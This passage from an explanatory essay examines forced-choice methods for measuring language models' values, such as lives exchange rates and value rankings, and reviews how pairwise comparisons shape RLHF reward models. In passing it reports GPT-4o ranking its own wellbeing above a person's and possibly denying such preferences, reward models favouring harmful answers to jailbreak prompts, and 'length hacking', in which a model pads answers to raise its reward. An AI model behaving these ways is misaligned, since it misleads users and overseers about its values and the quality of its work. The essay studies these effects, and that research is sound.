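P(x beats y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

As before, Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a value. To compare lives, the researchers varied how many people from a country were saved and fitted a curve to the utilities for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives and ln is the natural logarithm. The height of the curve, *b*, differs between countries. The slope, *a*, measures how strongly the model's answers respond to the number of lives. An exchange rate is the ratio of lives at which two countries' curves reach the same utility. If both curves have slope *a* and their heights differ by *g*, the rate is exp(*g*/*a*). For a height difference of 2.3, that gives:

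| Slope | Lives from the lower country that equal one from the higher |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 3 |
| 1 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | about 100 |

The difference between the countries is the same in every row. A rate of ten to one can therefore come from a strong preference between countries or from a weak response to the number of lives. A model that hardly distinguishes 100 lives from 1,000 will produce very high rates from a modest preference.

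In GPT-4o's answers, lives in Nigeria ranked highest, followed by those in Pakistan and India. Germany, Britain and the United States came last, with China in between. The full order of eleven countries ran roughly from poorest to richest. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

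They took the rankings seriously because the models' answers were coherent, and more so in larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% if the answers were chosen by coin toss. GPT-4o's ranking stayed much the same when the team translated the questions into six other languages, relabelled the options or placed the questions inside long programming logs.

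This is good evidence that the answers aren't random, but their coherence doesn't show what they are based on. Choices that follow a single attribute are always transitive, so a model that always favoured the poorer country would give transitive answers whether it cared more about the people there or had fallen back on a rule because it had to answer.

### "No preference" in every pair

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the lack of a neutral answer had produced the hierarchy. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same eleven countries, in every pairing and in both orders. One version used a four-point scale, which forced GPT-4o to favour one side. Its answers again produced a hierarchy. The other version added a fifth point in the middle, "No preference", which GPT-4o chose in 100% of the comparisons.

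The result resembles that of the human experiments on gender, and the same explanation could apply. A model may have a slight preference but a high threshold for expressing it. Khan and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that a model's answers are largely constructed in response to the question format.

However, hidden indifference cannot explain the exchange rates, because most of the questions behind them do not involve a tie. If the choice is between saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims, a model that valued all lives equally would save the 600 and would not need a neutral answer. A researcher can infer a rate of six to one only if the model gave up larger groups for smaller ones. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings of country pairs and did not derive rates from different numbers of lives, so their experiment does not explain those choices.

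Neutral answers also matter less on some other tests. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a neutral answer to several standard tests of social bias, including tests for stereotypes. Models used it, but their preferences rarely shifted by more than five percentage points, and when they did state a preference, they chose much as they had when forced. The models that abstained most were not reliably the least biased. GPT-4o would have looked perfectly fair if it had been tested only on how often it said "No preference".

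### Saying who dies

The original question also fails to say what happens to the other group when people from one country are saved, so a model may compare two pieces of news instead of choosing whom to save. News that an American has been cured of malaria is partly bad, because it means that an American had caught it. The same news about a Nigerian is simply good, because malaria is common in Nigeria. Someone who prefers the news from Nigeria may still value both lives equally.

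One reader of the study reran its published code on GPT-4o and mostly removed this ambiguity by adding the loss to each option, for example that 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die.

| Exchange rate | Original question | Question that also states who dies |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
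| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The order is the same in both columns, so these rankings pass the equivalent-question test, but the rates fail it badly. Mentioning deaths may have weakened GPT-4o's preference between countries, or it may have made the number of lives count for more. If the curves had become 3.4 times as steep while the preference stayed the same, the rate would have fallen from 6.2 to 1.7.

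The study's first author replied that the questions deliberately asked about the state of the world that each piece of news implies. Questions that state the deaths describe different states, the author argued, so nobody should expect identical utilities. The author also said the malaria example did not apply, because the questions mentioned only "terminal illness", which kills people everywhere. The team had also tried adding that the people "would otherwise die", to rule out differences in health care, and the rates barely changed.

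That last check is useful, but the first part of the reply is a large concession, because if the questions measure reactions to news, they do not measure what Mazeika and colleagues called the value of lives in the United States. Mazeika also reported that exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering, and accepted that a model has no single utility function for all contexts. On this view, a model has one set of values when it answers immediately and another when it reasons first. But quick answers could equally contain an error that reasoning corrects, as when a person notices that their choices conflict and changes one.

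### What "always A" can mean

When two options are close, many models give the same letter whichever option is listed first. GPT-4o tended to answer "A", while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has no other way to do so. In their example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when it compared $3,000 with a car, but it always chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns the constant "A" into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices much better.

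A simple bias towards "A" would also produce the better predictions. If being listed first adds a fixed amount to an option's appeal, the model will answer "A" in both orders whenever the difference between the options is smaller than that amount, even if it leans slightly towards the car. A small bonus would help distinguish the two explanations. A model that was exactly indifferent at $3,000 should take the money at $3,100. If it still answered "A" in both orders, it would either have a weak preference that the bias conceals or be unable to rank the two, like the person torn between music and law. The jumps to $1,000 and $10,000 are too large to distinguish these possibilities.

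This disagreement hardly affects the rankings, because averaging the two orders produces a tie whoever is right. But swapping the order cancels only habits that depend on position. If a model breaks ties in favour of the poorer country, it will do so whether that country is A or B, and the result will look like a firm preference. Slovic's students broke ties in much the same way.

### Values in principle and in dilemmas

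A ranking might also prove useful by predicting what a model does elsewhere. In *LitmusValues*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked sixteen values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, by how models resolve conflicts between them. They started with short questions, such as whether to lie to save a sick child, and had a language model expand them into detailed dilemmas with two possible actions. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action. The resulting priorities, including one as innocuous as care, predicted risky behaviour both in these dilemmas and on HarmBench, a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests.

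A forced ranking can therefore serve as a warning whether or not the model would endorse it. It is less useful for finding out what the model would say it values.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked sixteen values in two ways, by 24 models' answers to abstract questions about which of two values mattered more and by the same models' choices in 3,000 of the dilemmas. In some versions, the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". When the abstract questions allowed these answers, models gave one of them between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

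| Neutral answers allowed in abstract questions | Neutral answers allowed in dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| yes | no | much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| yes | yes | near zero or negative for many models |

The middle row is the best evidence here in favour of forced choice. When models could decline to rank values in the abstract, the rankings they still gave matched their forced choices in concrete cases fairly well. The forced dilemmas must therefore contain some real information about priorities, which had been hidden because forcing the abstract questions added answers that meant little. Agreement also rose with model capability in this condition (a correlation of 0.58 across sixteen models), but not in the other two.

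The apparent collapse in the last row is weak evidence about the models' values, because some models gave neutral answers in nearly all the dilemmas. A model that did so 99% of the time would leave only thirty choices for ranking sixteen values, and a ranking built on so few choices is mostly noise. The main result for such models is that they mostly declined to say that one value always came first, which is a sensible position on truthfulness and privacy.

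Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before presenting the dilemmas. A model that held the ranking should have followed it easily. Agreement between the ranking and the model's choices rarely improved and often fell, and for Anthropic's Claude models it fell consistently. An instruction that lists sixteen values may be confusing, but the result still counts against the idea that the stated ranking was guiding the choices.

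### One ranking or several?

A single model's answers may come from several rankings, as a council's votes come from its members' rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven freely downloadable models compare every pair among fifty items, using four wordings and both orders. For one set, characters from the Moral Machine, the models had to say which of two should be sacrificed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

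The researchers tested whether one ranking plus noise could explain such patterns. If a model has a single ranking with equally strong noise for every option, and it usually picks A over B and B over C, then it should pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B, and at least as often as it picks B over C. All the models broke this rule more often than chance would explain in nearly every set of items, even when the wording and order were fixed.

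This refutes Mazeika and colleagues less directly than it may seem, because their model gives each outcome its own amount of noise. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise is 4 for A and 0.5 for the others. By the formula above, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 92% of the time, and A beats C only 69% of the time. These rates break the rule even though the average utilities rank the outcomes A, B, C. But unequal noise can't produce a full cycle like GPT-OSS's, because in any pair the outcome with the higher average wins more than half the time.

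The two studies also asked about different things. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* range from parrots to the rights of AI systems, so three of them will often be far enough apart in value to rank easily. The fifty characters in the other study, who differ by age, sex and job, are much closer together. Models could therefore produce few cycles in the first set and many contradictions in the second.

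Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings. Before each answer, the model draws one of these rankings at random, and with probability α it ignores the ranking and tosses a coin:

P(A beats B) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

The coin tosses represent cases in which a model has no basis for choosing. If α is 0.2, even the most obvious winner loses 10% of the time. Because α is the same for every pair, the formula cannot represent a model that is indifferent between a man and a woman but has a firm view about children.

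Describing the models' answers about the Moral Machine characters took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one, which favored saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Human answers needed about 2.6. The largest human component, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma's ranking, but another, with 26%, favored saving doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. A single ranking computed from all the human answers would hide that second group.

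The mixture of rankings usually predicted choices between new pairs as well as or better than a single ranking did, but that does not show that each component is a set of values. The same method found several rankings when models compared the populations of American cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two components and forty-first in another. These differences cannot reflect competing values, because a city's population is a matter of fact. Chawla and colleagues call the city results structured confusion and interpret the moral results as plural values, but the choices look alike in both cases. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the components independently, for instance by checking the models' written reasoning.

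### Newer models

Later models do not all share GPT-4o's exchange rates. In a rerun of the method, Grok 4 Fast valued people about equally across race and sex. GPT-5 valued most racial groups almost equally but put white lives at about a twentieth of the others, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's values differed widely between groups. Forced choices can therefore produce equal values, so the format alone does not explain the unequal ones. But the rerun used a similar method to the original, so the format combined with the ambiguity about who dies may still explain them.

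The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, a website built by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), applies forced choices to newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The rankings cover prominent people, companies, countries, sports and Pokémon. A model might have to say which of two people it trusts more to do the right thing, or which of two countries it would rather see gain influence. The model gives a brief reason before picking A or B. The researchers ask each question once in each order and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the answers.

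The site presents the results as each model's own values. Three details of the method make that doubtful:

- The researchers drop refusals, so a model that declines most comparisons gets its ranking from the few it answers.
- They turn off the models' extended reasoning, although reasoning is what brought the earlier exchange rates closer to 1.
- They ask only once in each order, which can't distinguish a preference that a model expresses every time from one that it expresses 70% of the time in any given pair.

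The questions about people are more reasonable than those about lives, because trust depends on what a person has done, and a model could have good grounds for trusting one politician more than another. A ranking by trust doesn't show whose life the model values more, though one of the questions, "Who do you care about more?", is close to a question about that.

Anthropic uses pairwise choices to study which tasks its models prefer, in case the models have preferences that matter morally. It compared 3,600 invented tasks for Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card covers the subject. *Task Preferences*, a summary of the results, reports that the best predictors of a model's choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Mythos Preview's preferences followed difficulty more closely than those of any other model tested, and it was the first to favour tasks requiring more independent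 action. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, preferred more creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 did.

A model's preference for helpful and harmless tasks is weak evidence that it holds those values, because Anthropic trains its models to show these qualities and a model that merely repeated its training would choose the same way. A preference for difficult tasks is more informative, because a model giving stock answers about being helpful would have no reason to choose them, though training on hard problems might lead it to.

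The answer format also affects preferences between tasks. In a smaller test with twelve tasks, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered either in free text or in a format that forced them to pick one. Each model favored and disfavored the same tasks in both formats, but the strength of these preferences sometimes differed a lot. In free text, the models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, such as writing Holocaust denial and planning to indoctrinate schoolchildren, while the forced format still produced a ranking of them. Haiku wrote in one reply that it had no hidden preference between bad options.

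*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) requires the model to name its choice on the first line and then carry out the task or answer the question it chose. One part of the study covered 720 pairs of work tasks from different sectors of the economy. The researchers compare this design to experiments in which people receive the option they choose and so have a reason to choose sincerely. The comparison holds only if it matters to the model which task it does, which is part of what such experiments are meant to test. Still, a choice the model must act on is closer to real use than a hypothetical rescue.

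### Is "equal" a value or a trained answer?

Developers train models to treat people fairly, so GPT-4o may have answered "No preference" every time only because it learned to produce that phrase when a question mentions nationality. But its lean towards poorer countries also came from training, so if coming from training disqualified the answer, it would disqualify the lean too. Most people also learn their belief in equality, and we don't conclude from this that they don't hold it.

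A more useful test is whether the answer fits the model's other choices. A model that values lives equally should save the larger group regardless of nationality or wording. GPT-4o did badly on this test with the original questions and much better when the options specified who would die. Even then, a rate of 1.7 American lives per Japanese life would lead it to save 100 Japanese people over 160 Americans, unless the rate's difference from 1 is noise.

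Researchers also need questions to which "equal" is clearly the wrong answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) ran a check of this kind in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, using people's preferences instead of the models' own. They gave four models a person's ranking of some items and asked questions whose answers sometimes could not be determined from the ranking. For example, someone who likes pears better than apples and apples better than plums would not necessarily choose one pear over an apple and a plum together.

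The models often failed to recognise unanswerable questions when they had no explicit way to say that a question had no answer. They nearly always favoured the bundle with the single best item, even when that bundle held only one item and the other held twenty. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro spot unanswerable questions about which of two items a person preferred, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet also began to choose that option for questions that could be answered.

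The experiment was not about the models' own values, but both errors could easily occur in questions about lives. A model forced to choose may apply a rule that nothing in the question supports, and a model offered a neutral option may choose it by default. To detect the second error, researchers could ask whether to save one person or a thousand from the same country. If a model answers "no preference" there too, its "no preference" answers about nationality are weak evidence that it is neutral. The single-headset menus in St Andrews served as a similar control.

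Asking a model whether it is sincere does not settle whether it holds the values it expresses. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the concern that Mythos raised most often in interviews was whether its reports about itself were valid. It often noted that it might answer positively only because of its training, a reasonable doubt that the same training could have produced.

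GPT-4o's answers support a narrower conclusion than either headline. It consistently rated people equally when it had that option, and it leaned towards people from poorer countries when it was forced to choose. The second pattern may matter more in practice, because a model that has to rank job applicants or allocate hospital beds often can't answer "no preference". But those tasks are very different from a choice between two sentences about terminal illness, and adding one sentence was enough to lower the result from 6.2 to 1.7. To learn whom a model would favour in a hospital, researchers would have to give it realistic patient records and change only the nationality.

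## What does an AI system learn from forced comparisons?

Forced choices also shape how language models behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and developers train the model to write more answers like the ones people picked. Raheja and Pochhi call this the canonical approach to aligning language models with human values, and give GPT-4 and Claude as examples. If the picks imply a ranking of values that people don't hold, the model may learn to act on it.

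### From picks to behaviour

The training has four steps:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of good answers, so that it can follow instructions.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many questions, and annotators pick the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers fit a reward model to the picks. It gives each answer a single score, and fitting adjusts the scores until the gap between two answers matches the share of annotators who picked each one, as the Bradley–Terry model requires.
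4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

If the last step works perfectly, the chance that the model gives a particular answer changes like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model was equally likely to give either of two answers, and 73% of annotators picked the first, which puts that answer one point ahead.

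| Strength of the penalty (β) | How often the trained model gives the first answer rather than the second |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% |

With a weak penalty, the model almost always gives the answer that a moderate majority of annotators preferred. Without any penalty, it always gives the top-scoring answer, which Raheja and Pochhi describe as preference collapse. If the 73% were indifferent and broke the tie by the same rule of thumb, the trained model would almost always follow that rule.

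Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model on the picks directly, most often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO also relies on the Bradley–Terry model, so it has the same problem.

Giving annotators a neutral option may not help, because the standard formula has no place for a tie. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) let annotators answer "equal" but removed those answers before fitting the reward model. Deleting ties makes a preference look stronger than forcing people to break them at random. Suppose 30 people prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 find the two equal. If the 60 had to choose and tossed coins, A would win 60% of the picks, a reward gap of 0.4. If researchers deleted their answers instead, A would win 75%, a reward gap of 1.1.

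### Indifferent, torn or decided

A person who has trouble choosing may care about neither option or care a great deal about both. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) presents a model that separates the two cases. The model describes someone who judges automated decisions by several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting family. For each choice between options A and B, it calculates one total for how strongly these priorities favour A and another for B.

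If the total of the two sums is small, the person is indifferent. If the total is large but the sums are nearly equal, the person is in conflict. Otherwise the person has a preference. The table applies these rules, with invented numbers, to three choices about whom or what a runaway trolley should spare. In the table, a total is small if it is below 0.25, and the sums are nearly equal if they differ by less than a quarter of the total.

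| A or B? | Support for A | Support for B | State | Chance of picking A when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old sandwich or a plastic bag | 0.03 | 0.02 | indifferent | 52% |
| The person's mother or 1,000 strangers | 0.45 | 0.40 | in conflict | 62% |
| Ten strangers or one stranger | 0.40 | 0 | prefers A | 98% |

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two sums, so it treats the choice between the mother and the strangers as a slightly clearer version of the choice between two pieces of rubbish. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models are a special case of their own model, in which nobody is undecided and every priority can be applied to one decision at a time.

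There is some evidence that people are often undecided. Flanigan and Si examined interviews by Keswani and other researchers with 20 people, each of whom talked through three choices between kidney patients. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, and eight did so in at least two of the three choices. One person said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." But people who think aloud often hedge before they reach a firm view, so these signs don't show how many were undecided at the end.

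### Priorities that no single choice can reveal

Some people care about the overall pattern of decisions. Suppose Ann and Ben could each use either of two identical laptops, and a respondent wants each of them to get one. The respondent can't say who should get the first laptop without knowing who will get the second. If Ben will get the second, the first should go to Ann, and vice versa. Flanigan and Si assume that people weigh both possibilities equally. Under that assumption, the two possibilities cancel out, and the wish for fairness doesn't affect the answer.

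Suppose Ann is the sister of the respondent, who gives fairness a weight of 90% and family 10%. Since fairness cancels out, every answer leans towards Ann. A program that fits a standard model to these answers will put all the weight on family and give Ann both laptops. By the respondent's own weights, one laptop each scores 0.95, both for Ann scores 0.10, and both for Ben scores 0.

Flanigan and Si prove that in such cases neither more comparisons nor better statistics can recover the missing priority, because the respondent would give the same answers without that priority. Similarly, someone who wants 52% of a benefit to go to Ann and 48% to Ben will lean slightly towards Ann in every choice, and the program will give her the whole benefit.

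Real respondents may not behave like this. Someone who has just given the first laptop to Ann may remember that and give the second to Ben to be fair, but a model that treats each answer separately would record this as inconsistency. Similarly, many of Paulo and colleagues' participants chose alternating between victims as a rule for driverless cars, a priority that no single choice between one man and one woman could reveal.

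### What happens when the undecided must choose

Flanigan and Si also used simulations to measure how much damage forced answers do. Each simulated case had five candidates for a benefit, described by five features, and each of 40 simulated people cared about the features to different degrees. A program presented two candidates at a time, and the person chose which one should get the benefit. From these choices, the program estimated how much each feature mattered to that person. It assumed that nobody was ever undecided, but the simulated people sometimes were, and they then chose in one of three ways.

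The table shows how good the program's later decisions were, judged by each person's true priorities. A loss of 0% means that it always chose the best candidate. For an average case, a loss of 100% would mean that it always chose the worst.

| What undecided people did | Loss in an average case | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority that favoured one side | 1.1% | 17% |
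| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The program's decisions were nearly always good, but its estimates of the weights people gave their priorities were less accurate, off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. When undecided people followed their most important priority, much as in the prominence effect, the program overestimated that priority's weight in 38 of 40 runs. Forced answers may therefore be good enough for a system that makes routine decisions, even when they would be misleading as a published ranking of people's values. The worst cases are a reason for caution with decisions about kidneys, because a bad decision can harm a patient even if the program's decisions are good on average.

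These figures depend on how often people are undecided and how they answer when they are, and Flanigan and Si had to assume both. If everyone broke ties in favour of the same irrelevant feature, the loss could be larger.

In another set of simulations, the simulated people could say they were indifferent or torn, and the program used these answers. After 100 questions, its error in the weights was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. With forced choices the error was 0.16, even though the simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. When the program deleted the undecided answers, as Bansal and colleagues did with ties, the error was 0.34. These results are for a moderate level of indecision. Forced choices did better only when people were undecided about nearly everything.

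An undecided answer is useful because it shows that the two options are nearly balanced. If someone can't choose between a patient who would gain ten years of life and one who has two children, the two advantages must matter about equally to that person. A choice would show only which matters more. Matching questions also show when two advantages matter about equally.

Letting the simulated people distinguish indifference from conflict made almost no difference, so an "I can't decide" option would be enough for estimating the weights. However, Flanigan and Si assumed that people report indecision accurately, and they acknowledge that real people may choose this option to avoid effort. A program that took the deferrals on the single-headset menus in St Andrews at face value would have learned something false. Flanigan and Si's program also chose the most informative questions it could, and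 undecided answers may be less useful when the questions are random.

### Whose preferences does the score follow?

A reward model combines the picks of many annotators into one score for each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if annotators compare every pair equally often, the scores rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average share of the picks against the other answers. The AMCE in conjoint experiments depends on the same kind of count and has similar problems.

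Suppose that 55% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | +0.53 |
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

Most annotators prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, but B gets the highest score because everybody prefers it to C. The scores imply that 63% of annotators would pick B over A, but only 45% did. If developers removed C from the data, A would come first.

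B may still be the better answer to give. Nobody ranks it last, while 45% of annotators rank A last, so B is a reasonable compromise. But the developers probably never decided to favour compromises, and the result depends on which other answers the model wrote. If the third answer had been one that everybody ranked directly below A, A would have come first.

Annotators can also exploit this rule. If the 55% who want A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 45% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would rank first with 55%.

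Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain ten. The average user gains 1.2 points, but four in five users choose the answer that leaves the grant out. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such choices, however many there are, without some information about who made them.

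The scores provably rank the answers by average benefit if the noise in people's judgments is the same for every answer. The order goes wrong when people disagree more about some answers than about others, so this uneven disagreement is a bigger worry than random carelessness.

Annotators may also disagree because developers gave them different instructions. In one widely used dataset, annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then had each model score a safe answer and a harmful answer to each of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

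| Comparisons used in training | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreed with annotators about which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range tends to be wide where annotators apply conflicting standards, as with an answer that is helpful but dangerous. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range roughly halved the share of harmful answers that scored higher than the alternative, with little loss of helpfulness. Another version of the method reduced that share only to 20.3%. These figures describe only the scores, because the researchers did not train a chatbot on them.

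### Length, style and other distractions

Annotators who have no strong preference between two answers may choose based on whatever stands out, such as length. Raheja and Pochhi list "length hacking" among the common failures of this kind of training. If the reward model gives longer answers slightly higher scores, the language model can raise its score by padding its answers. Some newer methods correct for length to prevent this.

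Not every dataset has this length bias. Bansal and colleagues found no discernible difference in length between the answers their annotators picked and the ones they rejected, whether the annotators were people or the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo. Developers need to check their own data before they correct for length, or they may penalise answers that are longer for a good reason.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested language models as judges of answers, a job they often do in place of human annotators. The researchers added an irrelevant feature to one of the answers and checked whether the judge changed its verdict. Verdicts changed more often when the judge compared two answers than when it scored each one separately. Judges also avoided ties, even when the two answers were equally good.

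Part of this difference may come from the scale. A judge that scores in whole numbers may still give both answers a 7 when an irrelevant feature makes it slightly favor one. Rounding hides the small difference, so the scale works like a neutral option. A forced comparison has no neutral option, so any small difference can decide it.

However, comparing answers can draw attention to what matters. In Bansal and colleagues' study, people who rated answers one at a time gave higher ratings to denser answers, but they put more weight on accuracy when they compared two. As with Hsee's music dictionaries, seeing both options may help, because an error in one may be easier to notice when the other gets the same fact right.

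Bansal and colleagues turned each pair of ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, into a preference for one answer or a tie, and checked it against the direct choice between the two answers. The two disagreed for 58% of pairs with human annotators and 59.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. These figures overstate how often preferences reversed, because when two answers had the same rating, picking either one counted as a disagreement. The disagreements also tended to involve answers that were close in quality.

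The test format affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to select the best of several answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. When people compared the selected answers with a reference answer, the reward model trained on comparisons improved Alpaca's results by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the model trained on comparisons improved the results by 4 points and the one trained on ratings by 5. The models are very old, but the problem is not specific to them. A developer who trains and tests a model with comparisons may partly be measuring how well it suits that format.

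### Training on ties and cycles

Researchers have proposed several ways to lose less information. The simplest is to keep ties, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that allows them. Flanigan and Si report that Liu and colleagues tried this with language models in 2024 and also found that ignoring ties makes learning worse. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) criticise DPO and reward models for relying on comparisons of two options and for assuming that all annotators want the same thing.

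Cycles are harder to deal with, because no set of scores can fit them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that a more detailed reward model can make the problem worse. A crude reward model can't distinguish some answers and has to give them the same score, so it misses real preferences among those answers, but also any cycle. A more detailed model can distinguish them, but then has to rank them even when people's preferences among them form a cycle. In tests with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest for models of intermediate detail.

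Nash learning, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not use scores. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) explains that developers first train a model to predict which of two answers people would pick. They then look for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat more than half the time. If people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 2 to 1, the best mix gives each answer a third of the time.

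Nash learning can change the result even without a cycle. In the example with the 55% and the 45%, the ordinary reward model puts B first. Nash learning would always give A, unless a penalty prevented this, because a majority prefers A to each of the other answers. This satisfies the majority but leaves 45% of people with the answer they like least. Neither result is a technical error. Developers choose between majority rule and compromise when they select a training method, whether or not they realise it.

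Koriyama and Liang object that Nash learning is too pessimistic, because it prepares for an opponent who always picks the most damaging alternative. They propose starting with one answer and, in each round, moving to another with a probability that depends on how strongly people prefer it. They prove that when cycles are weak, both their method and Nash learning produce results close to those of ordinary training. Most of the correction for cycles comes in the second round, so developers may not need many rounds.

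Huang and colleagues instead kept the score and added a separate part for cycles. They tested their reward model on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a model recognises good answers.

| Language model used | Bradley–Terry | With a part for cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, all questions | 55.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2B, questions with several equally good answers | 37.3% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all questions | 70.1% | 71.0% |
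| Llama 3.1 8B, questions with several equally good answers | 73.5% | 74.5% |

Huang and colleagues take the second and fourth rows as evidence that their model handles ties better, but the percentages fit a set of 102 questions, so the improvement may be only two more correct answers for Gemma and one for Llama. The overall gains are also small, possibly because cycles are rare in ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers, or because the annotators' single picks contain too little information for the model to find the cycles.

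### Asking for reasons

Someone who wants Ann and Ben to have one laptop each can say so. Flanigan and Si propose that researchers first ask people to describe in words how a system should behave, and then use comparisons only to find out how much each priority matters. When a person gives a puzzling answer, the researchers could ask why and add any new priority to the list. People could also check and correct the list, which would make the endorsement test part of the method. Flanigan and Si have not tried this with real people, and they acknowledge that turning a sentence such as "don't neglect anyone" into a formula will often be difficult.

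Reasons can also improve AI judges. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied judges that write a critique of two answers before picking one. Such a judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason, since even a guess is right half the time. In one example, a judge correctly preferred one of two explanations of the French Revolution, but it praised that explanation's structure and called both factually correct. A human critic had pointed out historical errors in the other explanation.

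In Wang and colleagues' tests, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct picks and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with a flawed critique. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted a critique as flawed if it did not match a human critic's, and a judge might find a different but equally good reason. Judges trained to match the human critiques as well as the picks also picked the right answer more often. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers trained another model to predict which critiques would match, and they report that this worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data.

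Annotators who know they will have to explain their picks may rely even more on whatever is easy to put into words, such as a factual error, and less on whether an answer is tactful or clear. This would follow if, as Slovic suggested, people choose the option that is easiest to defend.

### When picks are good enough

Comparisons are still the usual choice for good reasons. Koriyama and Liang note that developers often find them easier to collect and more reliable than numerical scores. The advantage is greatest for complex tasks, such as Bansal and colleagues' example of a poem about roses and a lake in the style of Shakespeare. Annotators also use rating scales in different ways from one another, which isn't a problem with comparisons because nobody has to decide what a 5 means.

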